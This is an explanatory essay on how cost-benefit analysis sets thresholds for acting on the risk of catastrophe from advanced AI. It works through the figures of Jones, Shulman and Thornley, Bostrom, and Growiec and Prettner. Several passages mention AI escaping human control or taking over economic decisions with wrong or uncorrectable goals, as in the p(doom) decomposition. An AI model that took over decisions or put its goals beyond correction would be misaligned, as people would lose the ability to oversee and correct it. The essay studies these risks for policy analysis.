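# The stakes of advanced AI and how likely catastrophe must be to justify action

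## Probability, stakes and cost: how the calculation works

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task. Several companies are trying to build it. Those who expect them to succeed hope for cures for most diseases, longer lives and very fast economic growth. Many of them also fear that such systems could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and that humanity would not survive. Since the early 2000s, a few philosophers and economists have tried to weigh these benefits and risks using standard cost-benefit analysis.

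The calculation gives two thresholds. The first is how likely a catastrophe must be before it is worth paying to reduce the risk, which is often a fraction of a per cent. The second is how likely it can be before people do better not to build the technology at all, which can be far higher. These thresholds do not predict how likely a catastrophe is.

The risk of catastrophe a person would accept is easily confused with the risk they expect. In February 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02, and some readers took this 2% for his estimate of the danger. In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he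 had never given an estimate. He then gave one, also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. New evidence could raise that estimate to 10% without changing the risk he would accept.

### The terms

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $10.

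An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, take this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord and note that it excludes any disaster from which humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 0.1%, but the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. Shulman and Thornley base their own calculations on global catastrophes instead, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people.

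P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People tend to quote it as a bare percentage, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might bring down civilisation, calls for a defined event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, a time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. It also distinguishes catastrophes from existential outcomes. A civilisation-wide disaster need not end humanity's prospects, and people could permanently lose control of their future through slow institutional change without any disaster. P(doom) therefore has to combine the probability of a disaster that does end those prospects with the probability of a gradual, permanent loss of control.

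Well-known estimates don't meet that standard. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the odds of events going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Neither phrase gives a date, and both could describe a catastrophe from which the world later recovered.

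Comparing a catastrophe with a budget also requires a price for risks to life. US government agencies use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from the value people place on small changes in risk. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people each state what they would pay to lower their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, which would mean one fewer death on average across the group. If the average answer is $100, the group would together pay $10 million to avoid one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. It is not what anybody would pay to save a particular person from certain death. In practice, US agencies rely less on surveys than on people's behavior, especially the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. The example's round figure of $10 million is now rather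 low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

The value of a statistical life is fairly reliable when a programme lowers everyone's risk by a fraction of a percentage point, but much less so when someone multiplies it by a large probability. The EPA's rules typically lower a person's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* likewise defines the figure as a value per unit of risk for small changes in risk. A person who would pay $100 to escape a risk of 1 in 100,000 will not necessarily pay $1 million to escape a risk of 1 in 10, if only because most people do not have $1 million.

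### When protection pays

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would destroy something worth V. A protective measure costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk. The probability then falls by p × f, which is the risk reduction, and the measure pays when

p × f × V > C

Dividing both sides by f × V gives the action threshold, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the measure is worth its cost:

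p > C / (f × V)

Suppose the US government counts only the lives of its present population, 340 million people valued at $10 million each, for a total of $3.4 quadrillion. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all of them and that a safety programme costs $1 trillion. That is one part in 3,400 of the value at stake, so the programme is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.03 percentage points. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the risk must be at least about 0.3% to begin with.

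Nobody could raise $3.4 quadrillion, which is a unit price multiplied by a quantity. The economist Charles Jones puts average US output per person at around $85,000 a year (Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), so the sum is well over a century of national output. The programme would cost each American about $2,900 and reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 3,400, a more ordinary trade that the value of a statistical life describes well.

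The threshold depends heavily on f, the share of the risk that the programme removes. If the same programme removed half of the risk, the threshold would drop to 0.06%. It would be 3% if the programme removed a hundredth, and 29% if it removed a thousandth. A programme that removed less than one part in 3,400 would not be worth $1 trillion even if catastrophe were certain. The level of risk alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to fund the programme. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but thinks the programme would remove only a thousandth of it expects a reduction of 0.02 percentage points, and should reject the programme. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks the programme would remove a tenth of it expects a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, worth $3.4 trillion, and should fund it.

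To picture a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley suggest imagining an enormous set of worlds like ours. The worlds differ in whatever we are unsure about, and each possibility occurs in a share of them that matches how likely it is on the evidence. The measures would then prevent a catastrophe in one of every 1,000 worlds. Shulman and Thornley think a serious package of measures could easily achieve this, and perhaps it could, but the number remains a judgement because nobody can count the worlds.

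The example above generously assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that the benefit comes at once. Shulman and Thornley instead assume that a global catastrophe kills at least five people in nine. In their most cautious calculation, they also place the whole benefit ten years away and apply a 7% discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than present ones. This roughly halves the benefit. With both changes, the stakes in the example fall to a little under $1 quadrillion, and the threshold for a programme that removes a tenth of the risk rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Using $14.2 million instead of $10 million lowers the threshold to around 0.7%.

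A threshold of this kind makes the exact p(doom) less important. As Shulman and Thornley remark of their own case, it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. If a programme's threshold is 1%, someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% can both support the programme, provided they agree on how much of the risk it would remove. The median estimates of 5% or 10% that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers are also above that threshold.

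When the protective measure is a delay or a halt, though, the cost C is everything people would have gained from the technology in the meantime. If superintelligence could do even part of what its advocates hope, those gains may be worth far more than $1 trillion. The calculation then has to include the benefits directly.

### When going ahead pays

Let A be the value of staying put and B the value of success. Going ahead leads to catastrophe with probability x, and for now a catastrophe counts as zero. The expected value of going ahead is therefore (1 − x) × B, and this is greater than A when

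x < 1 − A/B

The right-hand side is the acceptable risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still has the higher expected value. Only the ratio of A to B matters, so neither has to be given in dollars. If success would be twice as good as staying put, the acceptable risk is 50%; if ten times as good, 90%; and if a tenth better, 9%. Aaronson's 0.02 would suit someone who thought that the answers to all the great questions would make the future about 2% more valuable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches 97% in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by measuring A and B in years of remaining life.

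The earlier condition assumes that catastrophe has a value of zero. If its value is D, the condition becomes x < (B − A)/(B − D). If A is 1 and B is 2, the acceptable risk is 50% when D is zero, as before, but falls to a third when D is −1. Anyone who fears lasting misery under a hostile AI, and not only death, needs this version.

The choice of A makes a larger difference. A should be the value of the best alternative to building superintelligence now. If that alternative is never building it, A is the value of life roughly as we know it, but if it is building it later with more care, A already includes most of B. If waiting would secure 95% of the value of success with no risk, then going ahead today is worth at most a 5% risk, however valuable success would be.

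### How one p(doom) can support opposite policies

Neither formula specifies whose good counts towards A, B and V. Bostrom distinguishes two standards. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now, or will exist whatever we choose, count. On the impersonal view, the value of possible future lives also counts, including those that will never begin if humanity dies out.

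Two people who both put the risk at 10% can still disagree about whether to build superintelligence now (the numbers are again only illustrative). The first takes the person-affecting view. She thinks superintelligence would double the value of the life that people alive today have left, and that many of them would die waiting for a safer version. Her acceptable risk is 50%, so she would go ahead. The second takes the impersonal view. He thinks nearly all the value at stake lies in the generations who will live if humanity gets through this period, however long that takes, and that a long wait would remove the danger and sacrifice 1% of that value. His acceptable risk is 1%, so he would wait. New evidence would not settle their disagreement if it left both their estimates at 10%.

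People may also differ over what a given policy would achieve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses Amodei's 10–25% estimate as evidence for a treaty, while Amodei runs a company at the front of the field. These positions can be consistent, because the paper describes the companies as stuck in a collective action problem. In the first formula, f may be close to zero for a single company that stops while its rivals carry on, but it could be large for a treaty that binds them all.

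Participants in the debate assign different values to these quantities. Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, holds that a risk of about 1% is enough to justify large public spending, even without counting future generations. In an earlier model, Jones found that how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify depends heavily on whether AI also helps people live longer. Bostrom argues that people alive today could have reason to run even a high risk, since they will otherwise die within decades. Those who take the impersonal view can accept very long delays, because the loss of all later generations outweighs almost anything the present one would gain by hurrying. Others refuse to weigh catastrophe against benefits in this way, and Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Still others doubt that anyone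 can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event reliably enough to guide policy.

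## Why a one per cent risk could justify large spending

A 1% chance of catastrophe is enormous by the ordinary standards of public safety, though it is well below the 10% or 20% that some AI executives and researchers quote. Several economists and philosophers have argued that it would justify far more protection than anyone now pays for, even if governments counted only people who are already alive. Richard Posner, a US federal judge and legal scholar, made an early version of the argument in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, using the value of life to argue that people's willingness to pay to avoid existential risks is high. Jones cites him as a forerunner, as do Shulman and Thornley, and their own papers give figures for the argument as it applies to AI.

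### What people paid to avoid Covid

Jones starts with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million people in the United States and had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back sharply on economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4%. In effect, the country spent that much to address a 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a comparable effort seems reasonable.

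Jones gives this comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The economist Judith Chevalier raises a different difficulty (Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*). People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, whereas a country that pays to prevent an AI catastrophe protects everybody, including countries that pay nothing.

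A second argument for large spending doesn't rely on Covid. At $10 million per statistical life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. That spending can be spread over several years because it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the catastrophe would come within the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate. However, the $100,000 figure is for removing the whole risk, and Jones assumes that spending would remove only part of it.

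### The three factors

Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and protection against a single catastrophe. This person should keep adding to protection until the last dollar spent on it does exactly as much good as the last dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to protection, the best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

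Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum, which means 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He assumes a 1% risk over the next two decades. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

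In the full model, Jones replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve. No amount of money removes all of the risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. His baseline has these assumptions:

- The risk is 1%, and the catastrophe, if it comes, comes after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of the risk.
- A full year's GDP would remove half of that half, which would bring the risk down from 1% to 0.75%.
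- A life is worth $10 million today, and future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. Assuming less effective spending also lowers the figure, to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, or to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part. Including one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%.

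Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from between 0% and 100%, and the other main quantities from similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

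These detailed results come from the March 2025 draft. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the chapter published later that year, repeats the main claim in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The only substantive change in the abstract is that it places the risk within "the next decade or two". An article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school repeats the simulation results and puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

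### How low the risk can be

The model also implies an action threshold. Jones shows that the best amount to spend is zero when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. At the baseline, ξ is 0.5 and T is 10. WTP is 0.6, because half of the 1% risk is removable and a life is worth about 120 years of consumption at this point in the calculation. That multiple is lower than 180 because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives, and Jones discounts the later ones. The product of ξ, T and WTP is 3, which is above 1, so the spending is worthwhile. WTP is proportional to the risk, so the product falls to 1 at a risk of about 0.3%, which is the threshold for action.

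There is a problem with this threshold and the percentages above. At the baseline, people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. The recommended programme costs 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP, and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. By Jones's valuation, that protection is worth about 40% of a year's GDP, so people would pay roughly four times its value to them. The cause appears to be that the model compares the protection from ten years of spending with only one year of lost consumption.

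Counting the cost of all ten years makes the threshold ten times higher. The table gives both thresholds under different assumptions about how much risk spending can remove. The first row is the baseline, which assumes that spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of the whole risk.

| Share of the whole risk that a year's GDP would remove | Threshold from Jones's condition | Threshold with ten years of costs |
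|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 1% | 8% | 83% |

With the full costs included, a 1% risk no longer justifies any spending at the baseline, but a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. Those two risks match the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, so someone who accepts the survey and expects the danger within a decade can still defend spending on this scale. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has to argue instead that the first few billion dollars would do far more good per dollar than the model assumes.

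The rough three-factor formula already favours spending, because its fixed effectiveness of 0.01 makes the earliest spending extremely productive. The resulting 1.8% is a share of one year's income. Spread over ten years, it is 0.18% a year, or about $55 billion annually for the United States.

### A cheaper package

Shulman and Thornley make the case with much smaller sums. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they combine to at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More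 than half of this risk comes from AI, for which Shulman and Thornley admit the estimates are the most speculative. They also acknowledge that the AI risk may be greatest more than a decade from now.

They then price a package of protective measures for the US government, including vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About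 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

Those figures are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

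Only a small share of this spending is for AI, though. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemic measures. A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if one of its parts would fail, so the ratio of 20 is weak evidence that AI research is worth funding. On the cautious assumptions, however, $10 billion is well spent even if it lowers the risk by only 0.0015 percentage points, which is about one part in 700 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for a decade. Shulman and Thornley also calculate that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only made pandemics like Covid less frequent. Such pandemics have happened about once a century, but there is no comparable historical frequency to support spending on AI safety research.

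The two papers also disagree about how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, and neither estimate is based on measurement. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, or more than $12 trillion for each 0.1 point. Shulman and Thornley expect a 0.1 point reduction to cost less than $400 billion, under a thirtieth as much. Some of the gap arises because they consider a wider set of dangers and the most promising measures against them.

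### Why leave out future generations

Counting the people who will never live if humanity dies out would have made the numbers in both papers much larger. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government should not base its policy on that reasoning. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Even for people who accept it, the premise justifies too much. If nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay researchers large salaries to avoid slightly risky technologies, or to maintain sealed underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation. Most voters would stop supporting a government that tried this.

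Cost-benefit analysis avoids the difficulty because it starts from what citizens themselves would pay for safety. US agencies already have to use it for major regulations. Shulman and Thornley also expect it to achieve almost as much, since most of the best measures against extinction are cheap enough to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and later measures add less once the early ones are in place. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 1%. Halving one of these probabilities lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

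### Everyone's death at once

The value of a statistical life reflects choices in which one person may die and everyone else survives. Jones multiplies this value by the whole population. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual, and Chevalier tries to find out how governments treat the risk of extinction in practice. Her test case is asteroids, which, like AI, could kill everyone and threaten even countries that spend nothing to defend against them.

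In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier puts total US spending on asteroid defence at $3 billion, a generous estimate. She guesses that this spending halved the danger, which lowered the ten-year chance of an impact that would wipe out the US population by about 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that is around 4,000 lives saved in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark is $7.5 million per life after he adjusts it for the ten-year wait.

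If the value were ten times lower, the cautious estimate of the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package would drop from $646 billion to around $70 billion, far below its cost. To be worthwhile, their $10 billion for AI would have to remove more than 1% of the AI risk, up from a seventh of 1%.

However, asteroid budgets may not reveal what people think their lives are worth. The estimate depends on Chevalier's guess about how much the danger has fallen, and she notes that it would be higher if further deflection work became more expensive or if DART worked better than NASA expected. She cites a 2023 Pew survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or people may find such small probabilities hard to judge. Each country also has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier describes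 Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly, as seemingly incontrovertible.

The standard value is still a reasonable guide to what safety is worth to people now alive, even if governments have not acted on it. If a woman would pay $1,000 to lower her own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, she gets the same personal benefit whether the danger is a car crash or a catastrophe that kills everyone else too. If she cares about her children, the catastrophe is worse. The risk reductions are also well within the range for which agencies normally use these values, since a tenth of a percentage point over a decade is 1 in 10,000 a year.

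### What the money would buy

The case is weakest on how effectively spending would reduce the risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls the argument from the value of life incomplete without an estimate of how effective mitigation is. His simulations have no such estimate. Instead, he assumes that spending a year's GDP could remove anything from none to 99% of the removable risk, with every value in between equally likely, and the average of 8.1% of GDP depends on that assumption.

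Some people who work on AI risk suspect that spending could even increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), asks how much risk a dollar removes. He says that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse, and he would worry about the net effect of $100 billion a year. No probability of catastrophe, however high, would justify a programme that raises the risk.

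Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. They base this on Ord's estimate of $10–50 million for 2020, so the figure may well be too low by now. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put AI safety spending at close to zero per cent of global GDP. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the existential risk, even if that risk is at the very low end of expert estimates. This is an estimate of what avoiding the risk would be worth, and it does not show that spending that much would be enough to avoid it.

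Even if true spending were $1 billion a year, it would be about a third of 1% of the $310 billion Jones has in mind. He told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and the gap is wide enough that this would hold even if his model had large errors. But the size of the increase matters. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over a decade is $1 billion a year, about ten times their figure for current spending, and it is easy to imagine laboratories and universities absorbing that much over several years. A budget of $310 billion would be as large as all AI investment in the United States, which Lashkari puts at about 1% of GDP. It would also be comparable to what the country spends on limiting climate change, which is 0.6–1.2% of GDP by his figures, but people have a much clearer idea of what to build to limit climate change. Jones has not set out a programme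 of that size. His suggestions include a tax on specialised AI chips to fund safety research, and a focus on narrow systems for purposes such as medicine.

He also suggests slowing AI development. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to curtail AI progress dramatically, and that people will not do this because AI is too valuable to them. Lashkari likewise notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect the development of AI itself. In Jones's model, income grows at the same rate however much people spend on safety, so the model leaves out the cost of such a slowdown.

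## How much risk faster economic growth could justify

Slowing AI down would deprive people of the growth it might have brought them. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs that growth against the risk of extinction. He finds that, under economists' usual assumptions about the value of extra income, greater wealth justifies a risk of only a few per cent, even if AI makes everyone extremely rich. A much larger risk makes sense only for people who would still value extra wealth highly after becoming many times richer. The result changes if AI also lengthens lives.

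### When to switch the AI off

Jones first imagines an AI people can run for as long as they like and then switch off for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that everyone dies. Jones sets g at 10% a year, which is deliberately generous compared with the 2% the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. For δ he tries 1% and 2%, values he calls "completely made up" in the 2023 working paper, which gives the full derivation. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the risk and growth come at the start and that survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever.

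Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by g in every later year, but it also brings a chance δ of losing all those years. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The extra year is worth having as long as

δ × v < g

so people should stop when v reaches g/δ.

In the United States today, v is about 6. A life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and Jones puts consumption per person at around $40,000. If δ is 1%, the first year of AI therefore brings a loss equal to 6% of consumption and a gain of 10%, so it is worth running. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so they should switch the AI off when v reaches 10.

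How rich they will be by then depends on their risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people have more of it. If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. The results for a yearly risk of 1% are:

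| γ | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. v reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times today's. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long with a 1% risk each year is about two in three. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

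Even much faster growth would hardly change the result for γ = 2. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, people should stop running it when v reaches 30. With logarithmic utility, they would run it for 80 years and accept a total risk of 55%, but with γ = 2 they would run it for only five years, at a total risk of just under 5%.

If δ is 2% and growth is 10%, g/δ is only 5. The value of a year of life, v, is already higher than that, so people should shut the AI down at once, whatever their γ. This result holds only narrowly, though. Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending puts consumption per person at $56,000, which would lower v to about 4.5. People with logarithmic utility would then run even the more dangerous AI for about five years.

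Richer people should also accept less risk than poorer people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would start running the AI at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, and would start running it only if the yearly risk were below 0.8%.

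### Why infinite wealth adds so little

In Jones's second model, people either adopt AI permanently or never do, and adopting it carries a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, an extreme version of what some people expect from superintelligence. Mortality either stays the same or halves. The table gives the acceptable risk in each case.

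| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, the risks in the second column are limited even though consumption becomes infinite, because well-being has a ceiling. With γ = 2, Jones's formula puts the value of a year of life at 7 − 1/c. That is 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.75 if it doubles again. The value can't rise above 7, so even infinite consumption would make each year of life only a sixth better than it is today.

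If people would otherwise stay at today's living standard forever, they should accept a risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, to reach the ceiling. But ordinary growth would also move them towards the ceiling more slowly, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1% in Jones's model. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the acceptable risk is 2.6%.

When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason not to rely on logarithmic utility for gains this large, even if logarithmic utility describes ordinary choices about money quite well.

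### Longer lives

Halving mortality raises the acceptable risk for γ = 3 from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how much life people get. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

Lower mortality accounts for most of the increase, as a short calculation shows. The model discounts future welfare by 1% a year, and mortality takes away another 1%. A constant stream of well-being that shrinks by 2% a year is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of well-being at its starting level. If mortality falls to 0.5%, the stream shrinks by 1.5% a year and is worth about 67 years. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 50/67, or 25%, even without any gain in income. Halving mortality is a large assumption, since it raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Bostrom bases his case for accepting a high risk on lives much longer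 than that.

The same calculation works for one person who discounts her own future at 1% a year, but Jones's planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date. Births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so part of the benefit is a larger population. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tests how much this matters by supposing that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if each additional person counts in full, and 36% or 8% in two versions where additional people count for progressively less. These numbers are rough, and the 36% depends on an arbitrary choice of unit for population, but they show that the 25–30% in Jones's table doesn't reflect only the benefit of people living longer.

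### Growiec and Prettner's much smaller figures

Growiec and Prettner reach far lower numbers for wealth alone in the 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*. They argue that growth can explode only if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold it back. A takeover can then end in extinction in two ways. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may begin with good goals that later go wrong and that nobody can correct. If p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong at the start, and p₄ that initially good goals cannot be corrected, then

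p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

If the AI is certain to arrive and take over, and p₃ and p₄ are both 10%, p(doom) is 19%.

They compare a world without a takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where it grows by 5% to 40%. In the simplest scenario, either an AI with the wrong goals kills everyone at once or the growth continues for ever. In another, extinction is certain but comes only after a period of rapid growth. The table uses their example of 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Its last column shows the acceptable risk recalculated with Jones's value of life.

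| γ | Acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Acceptable chance if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | 20 years | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as a realistic value of γ, so their main result for immediate extinction is 0.28%. (They write it as 0.0028%, apparently by mistake, since the calculated probability is 0.0028.) They also consider an AI that starts with good goals but may cause extinction after 50 years. With γ = 1.5, they would accept a 1.2% chance that nobody can correct such an AI. In another scenario, the yearly risk rises with consumption towards a fixed limit, and the highest limit they would accept is about 0.009% a year.

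These figures differ from Jones's mostly because they rest on a different value of life. Jones chooses his formula so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set well-being to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and measure consumption in multiples of that minimum. Their results match a starting level of about 47,000 times the minimum. At that level, someone with γ = 2 already has all but 1/47,000 of the well-being that any amount of wealth could bring, so further growth could add almost no well-being to justify the risk.

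This makes life implausibly valuable. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, which is not far from Jones's 6. With γ = 1.5 it is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's $40,000 a year, and with γ = 2 it is worth nearly $1.9 billion. People pay far less than that for safety. Substituting Jones's value of life and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16% for γ = 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% for γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner are right that the acceptable risk falls steeply once γ is above 1, but their figures are too low to use as a limit for policy.

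### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

Jones's first model makes AI look better than it should in one respect, because it assumes that growth stops when people switch the AI off. The economist Tom Houlden removes this assumption in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a blog post that summarises and extends Jones's paper. He assumes instead that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and he spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs.

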